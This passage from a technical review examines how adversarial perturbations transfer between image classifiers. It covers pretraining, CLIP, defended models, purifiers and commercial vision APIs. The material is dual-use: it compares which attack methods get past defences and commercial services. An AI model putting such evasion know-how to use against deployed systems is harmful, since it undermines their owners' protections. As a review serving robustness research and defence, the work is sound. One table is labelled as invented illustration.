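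The chest X-ray results are less clear. Attacks again transferred best when both networks were pretrained, but pretrained victims were also more vulnerable to surrogates trained from random weights. Against those surrogates, pretrained victims lost 0.19 and randomly initialized victims lost 0.11. Part of the effect therefore seems to be that pretraining made the victims easier to disturb, regardless of what the surrogate had learned.

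For lymph nodes, the effect was reversed. Attacks transferred slightly better between randomly initialized networks than between pretrained ones when the architectures differed, and much better when the architectures were the same. With the same architecture, attacks lowered the AUC to 0.41 for randomly initialized pairs and 0.61 for pretrained pairs.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest two ways pretraining could make networks more alike. Two copies of one architecture start from identical weights, which may lead them to learn similar features. Pretrained networks may also retain features from ImageNet. Shared starting weights can't explain transfer between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, whose weights don't correspond, so retained features probably matter too. Pretraining's effect on transfer was also largest where it improved the clean AUC most (by 0.08 on the retina) and reversed where it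 brought no improvement. This is reasonable support for the role of retained features, but the pattern covers only three tasks.

A second experiment is closer to the situation of a bird classifier, because the victims trained on only a tenth as many images and the surrogates on a separate set. When the surrogate and victim had different architectures, the attack lowered the AUC of pretrained retina classifiers from 0.88 to 0.45, but that of randomly initialized ones only from 0.61 to 0.60. This comparison is uneven because an AUC of 0.61 is not far above guessing, which leaves little room for the attack to lower it. The lymph node victims had more similar clean AUCs, 0.79 and 0.81, and the attack lowered them by 0.04 for the pretrained victims and 0.02 for the others.

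Random disturbance doesn't explain these results. Bortsova and colleagues shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. In their tests on randomly initialised networks, shuffled perturbations at this budget lowered the AUC by at most 0.01.

This is the most direct evidence that shared pretraining can increase transfer, and for some tasks the increase is very large. Transfer doesn't require shared pretraining, because attacks between randomly initialised networks also worked on all three tasks. But each surrogate learned the same task as its victim from the same kind of images, so the experiments can't show how much pretraining adds when the surrogate recognises dogs and furniture and the victim recognises aircraft.

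Given these results, Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of critical medical systems to consider training from random weights, if this doesn't reduce accuracy much. They recommend it only alongside other defences.

### Victims with no ImageNet weights

A victim that never had ImageNet weights can't have inherited anything from them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by attacking classifiers with hand-designed features. The features are a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides a greyscale version of the image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell point in each direction. A simple classifier then predicts the label from those numbers.

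Hsain and colleagues used a VGG-16 surrogate that was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10, the same dataset used to train the HOG classifiers. They report that the HOG classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4, and conclude that adversarial vulnerability is "a fundamental property of image classification systems".

The experiment supports much less than that, because it tested the classifiers on their own training images. The table compares the results for one HOG setting with the accuracy of the same kinds of classifier on held-out images.

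| Classifier | Held-out pictures, clean | Training pictures, clean | Training pictures, one-step attack | Training pictures, ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

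The nearest-neighbour classifier labels a picture from the three most similar training pictures. If the picture is in the training set, it is one of those three, an advantage that a small disturbance can spoil. Even after the stronger attack, this classifier was more accurate than it is on clean pictures it hasn't seen. The kernel support vector machine, which had the largest reported losses, fell from 74.3% to 31.0% accuracy, close to its 33.4% on held-out pictures. Much of the damage to both classifiers may therefore be a loss of memorised answers, which random noise might also have caused. Hsain and colleagues report no test with noise.

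The linear support vector machine is more informative because it had memorised almost nothing, yet the one-step attack still lowered its accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4%. If noise would have lowered it much less, this would be good evidence that perturbations from a neural network disturb edges that any classifier could use. The one-step attack did more damage than the ten-step attack in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting, which fits the known tendency of longer attacks to overfit the surrogate. Qin and colleagues' sine-wave stripes succeeded on several datasets, which also suggests that classifiers are vulnerable to changes in simple edges and textures.

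CLIP is a stronger test because it learned from captions instead of ImageNet's labels. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) attacked CLIP with adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 surrogates. Some of these surrogates had been adversarially trained, which means they had learned to classify pictures correctly even after an attacker altered them. The size of the alterations used in training determines how robust the network becomes.

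Springer and colleagues used targeted attacks, which largely removes the need for a noise baseline, since random noise would almost never produce the chosen class out of 1,000. The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16, using the loss that was most effective on ordinary surrogates. Training strength is the largest change used in adversarial training, measured as a distance over the whole image, so it isn't comparable to the budget.

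| ResNet-50 surrogate | VGG-16 | ViT (a transformer) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Slightly robust (training strength 0.1) | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| More robust (training strength 1) | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Adversarial examples made with an ordinary ImageNet surrogate almost never caused CLIP to predict the target class, but those made with the more robust surrogate did so for about a quarter of the images. CLIP was not initialized from ImageNet weights, and it differed from the surrogate in architecture, training data and training task. The two networks must therefore respond to some of the same patterns. CLIP's large set of internet training images no doubt includes many like ImageNet's, so this result can't show that a network trained only on X-rays, for example, would respond to those patterns.

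Springer and colleagues then tested features directly by altering one picture until the surrogate's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to a second, unrelated picture. If the victim uses the same features, its responses to the two pictures should also become similar. With VGG-16 as the victim, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 for an ordinary surrogate and 0.53 for a slightly robust one. It fell back to 0.33 for the most robust surrogate they tried, perhaps because that network had learned to ignore fragile patterns that VGG-16 still uses.

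For CLIP, the similarity rose from 0.53 with an ordinary surrogate to 0.61. Springer and colleagues call 0.61 high, but the ordinary surrogate's attacks on CLIP nearly always failed even at 0.53. CLIP probably gives fairly similar responses to any two photographs, so the rise of 0.08 is better evidence than 0.61 itself.

The ordinary surrogate's results also count against a simple version of the inheritance explanation. Its similarity was only 0.085 with EfficientNet-B4 and 0.066 with the transformer ViT, although all three networks were trained to classify ImageNet. Training on ImageNet evidently doesn't give two networks the same late features. However, a pretrained victim inherits actual weights, which is a much closer connection than shared training data, and earlier layers may have more in common than the second-to-last.

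### Different labels and different training methods

Another way to look for shared features is to give the surrogate and the victim no classes in common. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tried this with targeted attacks. The difficulty is that if the attacker wants the victim to classify an image as a spider and the surrogate has no spider class, the attacker has no spider score to raise on the surrogate.

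Their solution is to find a stand-in. The attacker first sends the victim some clean pictures from the surrogate's classes and records the predictions. If the victim often labels beetles as spiders, then "beetle" can serve as the proxy for "spider". This needs a few queries in advance, but no perturbed pictures. The attacker then changes the picture x to x′ so as to maximise

(1/|L|) Σ_ℓ [ p(proxy | f_ℓ(x′)) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x′) − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖ ],

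where L is a set of the surrogate's layers, f_ℓ is the response of layer ℓ, and η is a weight. The first term is the probability, estimated by a small extra model, that the layer's response comes from a picture of the proxy class. The second rewards moving the response away from its clean value, as in neural representation distortion.

Inkawhich and colleagues grouped ImageNet's narrow classes into 30 broad ones and divided them between surrogates and victims in two ways. In the easier test, surrogates and victims each had some kinds of dog, cat and vehicle. In the harder one, the surrogates had all the dogs and the victims had all the cats and vehicles. They also used ImageNet surrogates to attack Places365 scene classifiers. In every setting, they could reliably make victims predict a variety of target classes, and attacking middle layers worked better than attacking the final scores.

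The correspondences between classes were mostly intuitive, in that victim networks tended to classify insects as spiders, and boats and trains as large vehicles. This suggests that the attack changes features that both networks use to some extent, which is good evidence that transfer doesn't depend on a shared list of labels. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because all 30 classes came from ImageNet. Both sides were therefore trained on the same kind of photograph, as they were when Naseer and colleagues trained networks from scratch on two halves of ImageNet. Any network that had started from ImageNet weights would also have been trained on the other side's classes.

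*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that attacks mostly don't transfer between networks that learned from the same pictures by different methods. They should transfer if they exploit features that any vision model learns. The paper compared ordinary training on labels with three kinds of self-supervised training: matching different views of a picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. Each network then received a simple classifier on top, so that the same label-based loss could be used to attack all four.

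Attacks transferred well among ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 when all three were trained on labels. They transferred poorly between networks trained with different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s, so the training method mattered more than the architecture.

Li and colleagues explain this with "non-robust features", patterns that mean nothing to people. Naseer and colleagues thought their own perturbations act on these features. Li and colleagues built one version of CIFAR-10 containing only the non-robust features that a classifier trained on labels uses, and another containing only the robust ones. They trained networks on each version and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on ordinary pictures. The network that learned by matching views kept 79% of its usual accuracy with robust features but only 43% with non-robust ones. The lowest share kept with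 non-robust features, among the four training methods, was 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

This result is a serious problem for the strongest claim about general features. It doesn't support inheritance either, because the networks were trained on the same images and the attacks still failed. It suggests that learning to predict labels gives networks a specific weakness in common. That would help explain why attacks transfer so well among ImageNet classifiers, and why attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected CLIP.

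The slightly robust surrogates fit this account too. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fragile shortcuts, so attacks on it have to disturb patterns that networks trained in other ways also use. The dSVA generator's results are harder to explain this way. Its surrogates had learned without labels, yet it fooled label-trained ImageNet classifiers on most pictures. Training on many pictures may steer a generator away from shortcuts that a per-picture attack would exploit.

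### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Bortsova and colleagues varied pretraining but kept the dataset the same, while the cross-dataset experiments varied the dataset without controlling pretraining. None of these studies varied both. Doing so would require at least two surrogates, one trained from scratch on ImageNet and the other on a different large dataset, such as Places. It would also require three versions of each victim, one each starting from random, ImageNet and Places weights, with the same architecture and the same training on, for example, aircraft images.

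The second surrogate is essential for testing inheritance. An ImageNet surrogate might do the most damage to victims pretrained on ImageNet only because that pretraining makes them fragile, as it seems to have done for chest X-rays. If inheritance is the reason, a Places surrogate should do the most damage to victims pretrained on Places.

The next table gives invented results for the two extreme cases. Each figure is the fooling rate of the perturbations minus the fooling rate of the same perturbations with their pixels shuffled.

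| Victim's start | Inheritance: ImageNet surrogate | Inheritance: Places surrogate | General features: ImageNet surrogate | General features: Places surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 40 | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| Places | 10 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Random | 5 | 5 | 35 | 30 |

Let D(s, v) be the net fooling rate of surrogate s on a victim that started from v, with I for ImageNet and P for Places. The advantage of a shared history is then

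½ [D(I, I) + D(P, P) − D(I, P) − D(P, I)].

In the inheritance case this is ½ (40 + 40 − 10 − 10) = 30 points. In the other case it is ½ (35 + 30 − 35 − 30) = 0, even though the ImageNet surrogate is stronger overall. Real results would probably fall between the two, and the bottom row would then show how much transfer remains when the victim has inherited nothing.

The victims should also have similar clean accuracy, because a poor classifier may change its predictions easily or have little accuracy to lose. Matching accuracy is difficult on small datasets, where training from random initialization usually gives worse results, so the victims' dataset would have to be large. The generators should train on images from neither source, such as paintings, so that these images don't favour one surrogate.

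Running the experiment with both the fooling-gap loss and a middle-layer loss would also test the suspicion that the feature generator's lead on birds, cars and aircraft comes from middle layers the victims inherited from ImageNet pretraining. If it does, the lead should shrink on victims trained from random initialization. If the lead stays the same, the feature objective is better at finding weaknesses that separately trained networks share.

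## Results against defended and deployed models

Almost every victim described so far was an undefended research model, but the owner of a real system can add defenses. Adversarial training, which made some of Springer and colleagues' surrogates more robust, can also protect a victim. It adds perturbed pictures, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data. Purification tries to remove any perturbation from each picture before it reaches the classifier, which stays unchanged.

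### Ensemble adversarial training

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* tests the fooling-gap generator on three ImageNet classifiers defended by ensemble adversarial training, meaning they were trained partly on perturbed pictures made on several other networks. The surrogate was an ordinary Inception-v3, and the budget was 16. Some of the attacks add smoothing, which blurs the generator's output before clipping or, in a per-image attack, blurs the gradient at each step. The table gives fooling rates on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

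| Attack | Defended Inception-v3, first version | Defended Inception-v3, second version | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image, diverse inputs | 24.2% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| The same, smoothed | 46.9% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| Generator, paintings | 69.3% | 74.6% | 64.8% |
| The same, smoothed | 85.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% |
| Generator, ImageNet | 55.4% | 60.5% | 36.4% |
| Generator, comics | 39.3% | 46.8% | 23.3% |

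On the first victim, the paintings generator reached 69.3% without smoothing and 85.2% with it. The best per-image attack from the same surrogate reached 46.9% with smoothing, so it should be compared with the 85.2%. Over the three victims, the generator averaged 81.7% and the per-image attack 43.8%, a difference of 38 percentage points. The paper reports this as an absolute gain of 86.5%, but that figure is the relative gain.

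The images used to train the generator mattered much more here than on ordinary victims. All three unsmoothed generators fooled an undefended Inception-v4 on more than 99% of pictures, but their results on the first defended victim differ by up to 30 points. (The table leaves out the smoothed comics generator because its published results are identical to those of a per-image attack from another surrogate, probably through a copying error.)

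The generator trained on paintings did less well in a second test, on 5,000 other ImageNet pictures. At the same budget and without smoothing, it raised the first victim's error rate by 33.9 points, compared with 32.5 for an older universal pattern designed to beat defences. Smoothing increased the generator's figure to 47.8. The first test used a different measure, but that can account for at most 20 of the 35 points between its result of 69.3 and the 33.9 here, because this victim classifies about 90% of the 1,000 clean pictures correctly.

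### Training length

Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on paintings and tested it throughout training against an ordinary and a defended version of Inception-ResNet-v2. With each pass through the paintings, the generator tended to fool the ordinary version more often and the defended version less often. The team therefore trained for ten passes when attacking ordinary models and stopped early when attacking defended ones.

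They think the two kinds of model rely on different features. As training continues, the generator settles on perturbations that work on ordinary networks but that the defended model has already learned to resist. The early perturbations were also smoother, while the later ones had strong local patterns. This fits the effect of blurring, which helped against the defended models and slightly weakened the attack on ordinary ones.

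An attacker can't tell when to stop from the surrogate alone and needs a defended model to test on. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, found the same problem with a per-image attack. Its success against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising until the end of the run.

### Stronger adversarial training

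Ensemble adversarial training is a weak test by later standards because it generates its perturbations on other, fixed networks. A classifier can learn to resist those perturbations and remain vulnerable to different ones, such as smoother ones. Stronger methods generate new perturbations against the classifier's current parameters throughout training, so it can't just learn to resist a fixed set.

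The effectiveness of neural representation distortion, the per-image feature attack, depends heavily on the type of defence. Naseer and colleagues also compared it with the label-based diverse-inputs attack on defended classifiers, again crafting the adversarial examples on VGG-16 with a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives accuracy, and its first row repeats the result on an undefended model.

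| Victim | Clean | Feature distortion | Diverse inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 95.3% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 94.3% | 27.7% | 31.6% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarially trained | 90.2% | 54.2% | 32.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 96.9% | 75.3% | 56.3% |

The feature attack beats the label-based attack on the first two victims but trails it by about 20 points on the other two, so a lead on ordinary models did not predict the ranking on those two. Naseer and colleagues suggest that the label-based attack benefits from information about the surrogate's class boundaries, which the feature attack ignores.

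On CIFAR-10, they attacked a classifier trained with one of the stronger methods. At a budget of 8, feature distortion lowered its accuracy only from 87.62% to 86.99%, whereas the undefended residual network had lost 57 points. The label-based attacks did little better, lowering it to 85.54% at best. They made all these perturbations on a small ordinary network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more robust surrogate would have done better. Springer and colleagues' results with slightly robust surrogates suggest that it could have.

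### Filters and purifiers

Filtering is the simplest way to purify a picture. Naseer and colleagues tried JPEG compression, a median filter and total variation minimisation, which removes small fluctuations while preserving large edges. Compression barely helped. The strongest setting of total variation minimisation raised Inception-v3's accuracy under feature distortion from 5.1% to 24.0%, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 6.5 points. Under the diverse-inputs attack, the same filter raised accuracy only from 12.9% to 15.8%, so feature distortion was again no longer the stronger attack. For the object detector RetinaNet, the median filter made the attack more effective.

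A trained purifier can be more selective. Naseer and colleagues trained their neural representation purifier (NRP) to restore pictures altered by self-supervised perturbation, their own feature-distorting attack. A fixed ImageNet network extracts features from the restored picture and the clean original, and training brings the two sets of features closer together. At the same time, a critic network, like the discriminator in a GAN, learns to tell restored pictures from clean ones, and the purifier learns to fool it.

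The method uses no class labels, so a model owner can put the same purifier in front of a classifier, a detector or a segmentation network. The design assumes that restoring the features will also undo attacks built in other ways.

*Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) tested its attack against the NRP defense in a cross-domain setting, where the surrogate learns from different kinds of pictures than the target model. The surrogate was an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild pictures, trained on MS-COCO, paintings or comics. The attack lowered the average accuracy of NRP-protected convolutional networks and transformers more than the earlier methods did.

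### Five defences in a 2026 benchmark

The February 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues gives a more current picture. Besides NRP, it includes a network adversarially trained by a 2020 method and three other defences:

- HGD is a denoiser trained to restore a classifier's high-level features.
- Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on the label.
- DiffPure buries the perturbation under random noise, then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the picture.

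The table gives success rates at a budget of 16. These rates include pictures the victim would have misclassified without an attack, so the plain ten-step attack, which transfers poorly, serves as a rough baseline.

| Defence | Plain ten-step attack | Fooling gap | Feature separation | dSVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 42.5% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 72.7% |
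| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 31.3% | 29.4% | 33.2% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 15.3% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 46.9% |

Against adversarial training, the generators gain at most 3 points over an attack that hardly transfers. Most of the 42% is probably the network's ordinary error rate. The fooling-gap generator's 2019 results on ensemble-trained models are therefore weak evidence of how it performs against stronger forms of the defence.

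HGD stops the plain attack but almost none of the images from the two older generators. NRP does better against dSVA than against anything else in the table, but it lets through about 70% of the images from both older generators. One of these generators, feature separation, maximises much the same distance as the attack that NRP was trained to undo. A purifier trained on one feature attack evidently doesn't stop another that uses a different network to produce the perturbation.

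Neither objective is clearly better. The fooling gap does better than feature separation against four of the five defences, but with 1,000 test images, only the 6.5-point lead on DiffPure is much larger than chance would produce.

The defences are also weaker against some other transfer attacks. OPS, a per-image method that averages gradients over many altered versions of the picture and randomly shifted inputs, succeeded on 60.9% of pictures against adversarial training and 88.9% against DiffPure. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate first, reached 70.8% against adversarial training. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing categories of attack directly, partly because an attacker can combine them. Still, the results show that transfer attacks can succeed more often than the generators did. The surrogate's training may matter more here than the choice between the two objectives.

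### The attacker's assumed knowledge

All five defences in the benchmark protect ImageNet classifiers, so the attacker's task is easier than it would be against an unfamiliar system. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the victim, what the victim returns, how much the attacker's data overlaps with the victim's training data, and how much data the attacker has.

They place the fooling-gap generator, feature separation, BIA, Fast Feature Fool, representation distortion, and Qin and colleagues' attack in one of the most demanding categories. In this category, the attacker can download a pretrained surrogate but sends no queries and has no data that overlaps with the victim's. They also list Qin and colleagues' attack and BIA under partial data overlap.

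This is generous to many of the experiments, because under Suya and colleagues' rule, overlap depends on the data used to pretrain the surrogate. The advertised 99% result, the tests on ensemble-trained victims and the benchmark therefore all involve complete overlap. A bird classifier that started from ImageNet weights would involve partial overlap.

The review also finds no work on attackers who have plenty of data that differs from the victim's, a situation it describes as common in practice. But a generator trained on 80,000 paintings seems to be an example of such work, so the gap is smaller than the review suggests.

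Suya and colleagues recommend testing attacks in harder settings, such as targeted attacks, smaller budgets and adversarially trained victims. In their tests, attacks that performed almost equally well on ordinary models differed by as much as 30 points on a defended one. However, one of their two defended victims was the same type of ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 that the fooling-gap generator had already fooled on most pictures in 2019, so including it may not make the test much harder.

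### Commercial vision services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested transfer attacks on four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They took 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and perturbed each one under 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, producing 36,000 images. They trained the surrogates on only about 4,000 photographs of those classes, though some surrogates started from ImageNet weights.

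Scoring the answers was difficult because a service may return several labels, each with a confidence score, and may label a baseball "sports". Mao and colleagues listed by hand the labels that counted as correct for each class. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS and below 10% for the other two. They counted an attack as successful if no correct label remained. An attack on Google or AWS could therefore succeed by lowering the confidence in "baseball" from 55% to 45%, even if the service returned no new label.

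The next table gives average results for the ResNet surrogates. The last column is the share of pictures for which the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

| Service | Correct label lost | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These averages are the success rates expected for an inexperienced attacker who picks a combination at random. Mao and colleagues warn against using them to rank the services, because the results depend on the ten classes and the hand-made lists. Even so, the rates are far below those the best attacks achieve on undefended ImageNet classifiers.

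A one-step attack removed the correct label 7.3 points more often than a universal pattern did, but a many-step version did so only 0.3 points more often. Longer attacks are known to overfit the surrogate, and this seems to weaken them against commercial services too. Starting the surrogate from ImageNet weights lowered success by about 2 points, so there was no sign that the services shared a useful weakness with ImageNet-pretrained networks. But this is weak evidence about pretraining in general, because Mao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of those surrogates.

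No surrogate architecture was consistently best, whereas the feature distortion attacks described earlier depended heavily on VGG. The overall size of a perturbation, summed across the picture, predicted success better than the largest change to any one pixel. This might favour generators that change many pixels by close to the maximum allowed amount.

Mao and colleagues didn't test that possibility. None of their nine attacks uses a trained generator or a middle-layer loss, and the generator experiments described above all attacked research models. These results therefore don't show how often a generator trained on one dataset would fool a commercial service. The providers may also have replaced their models since 2022.
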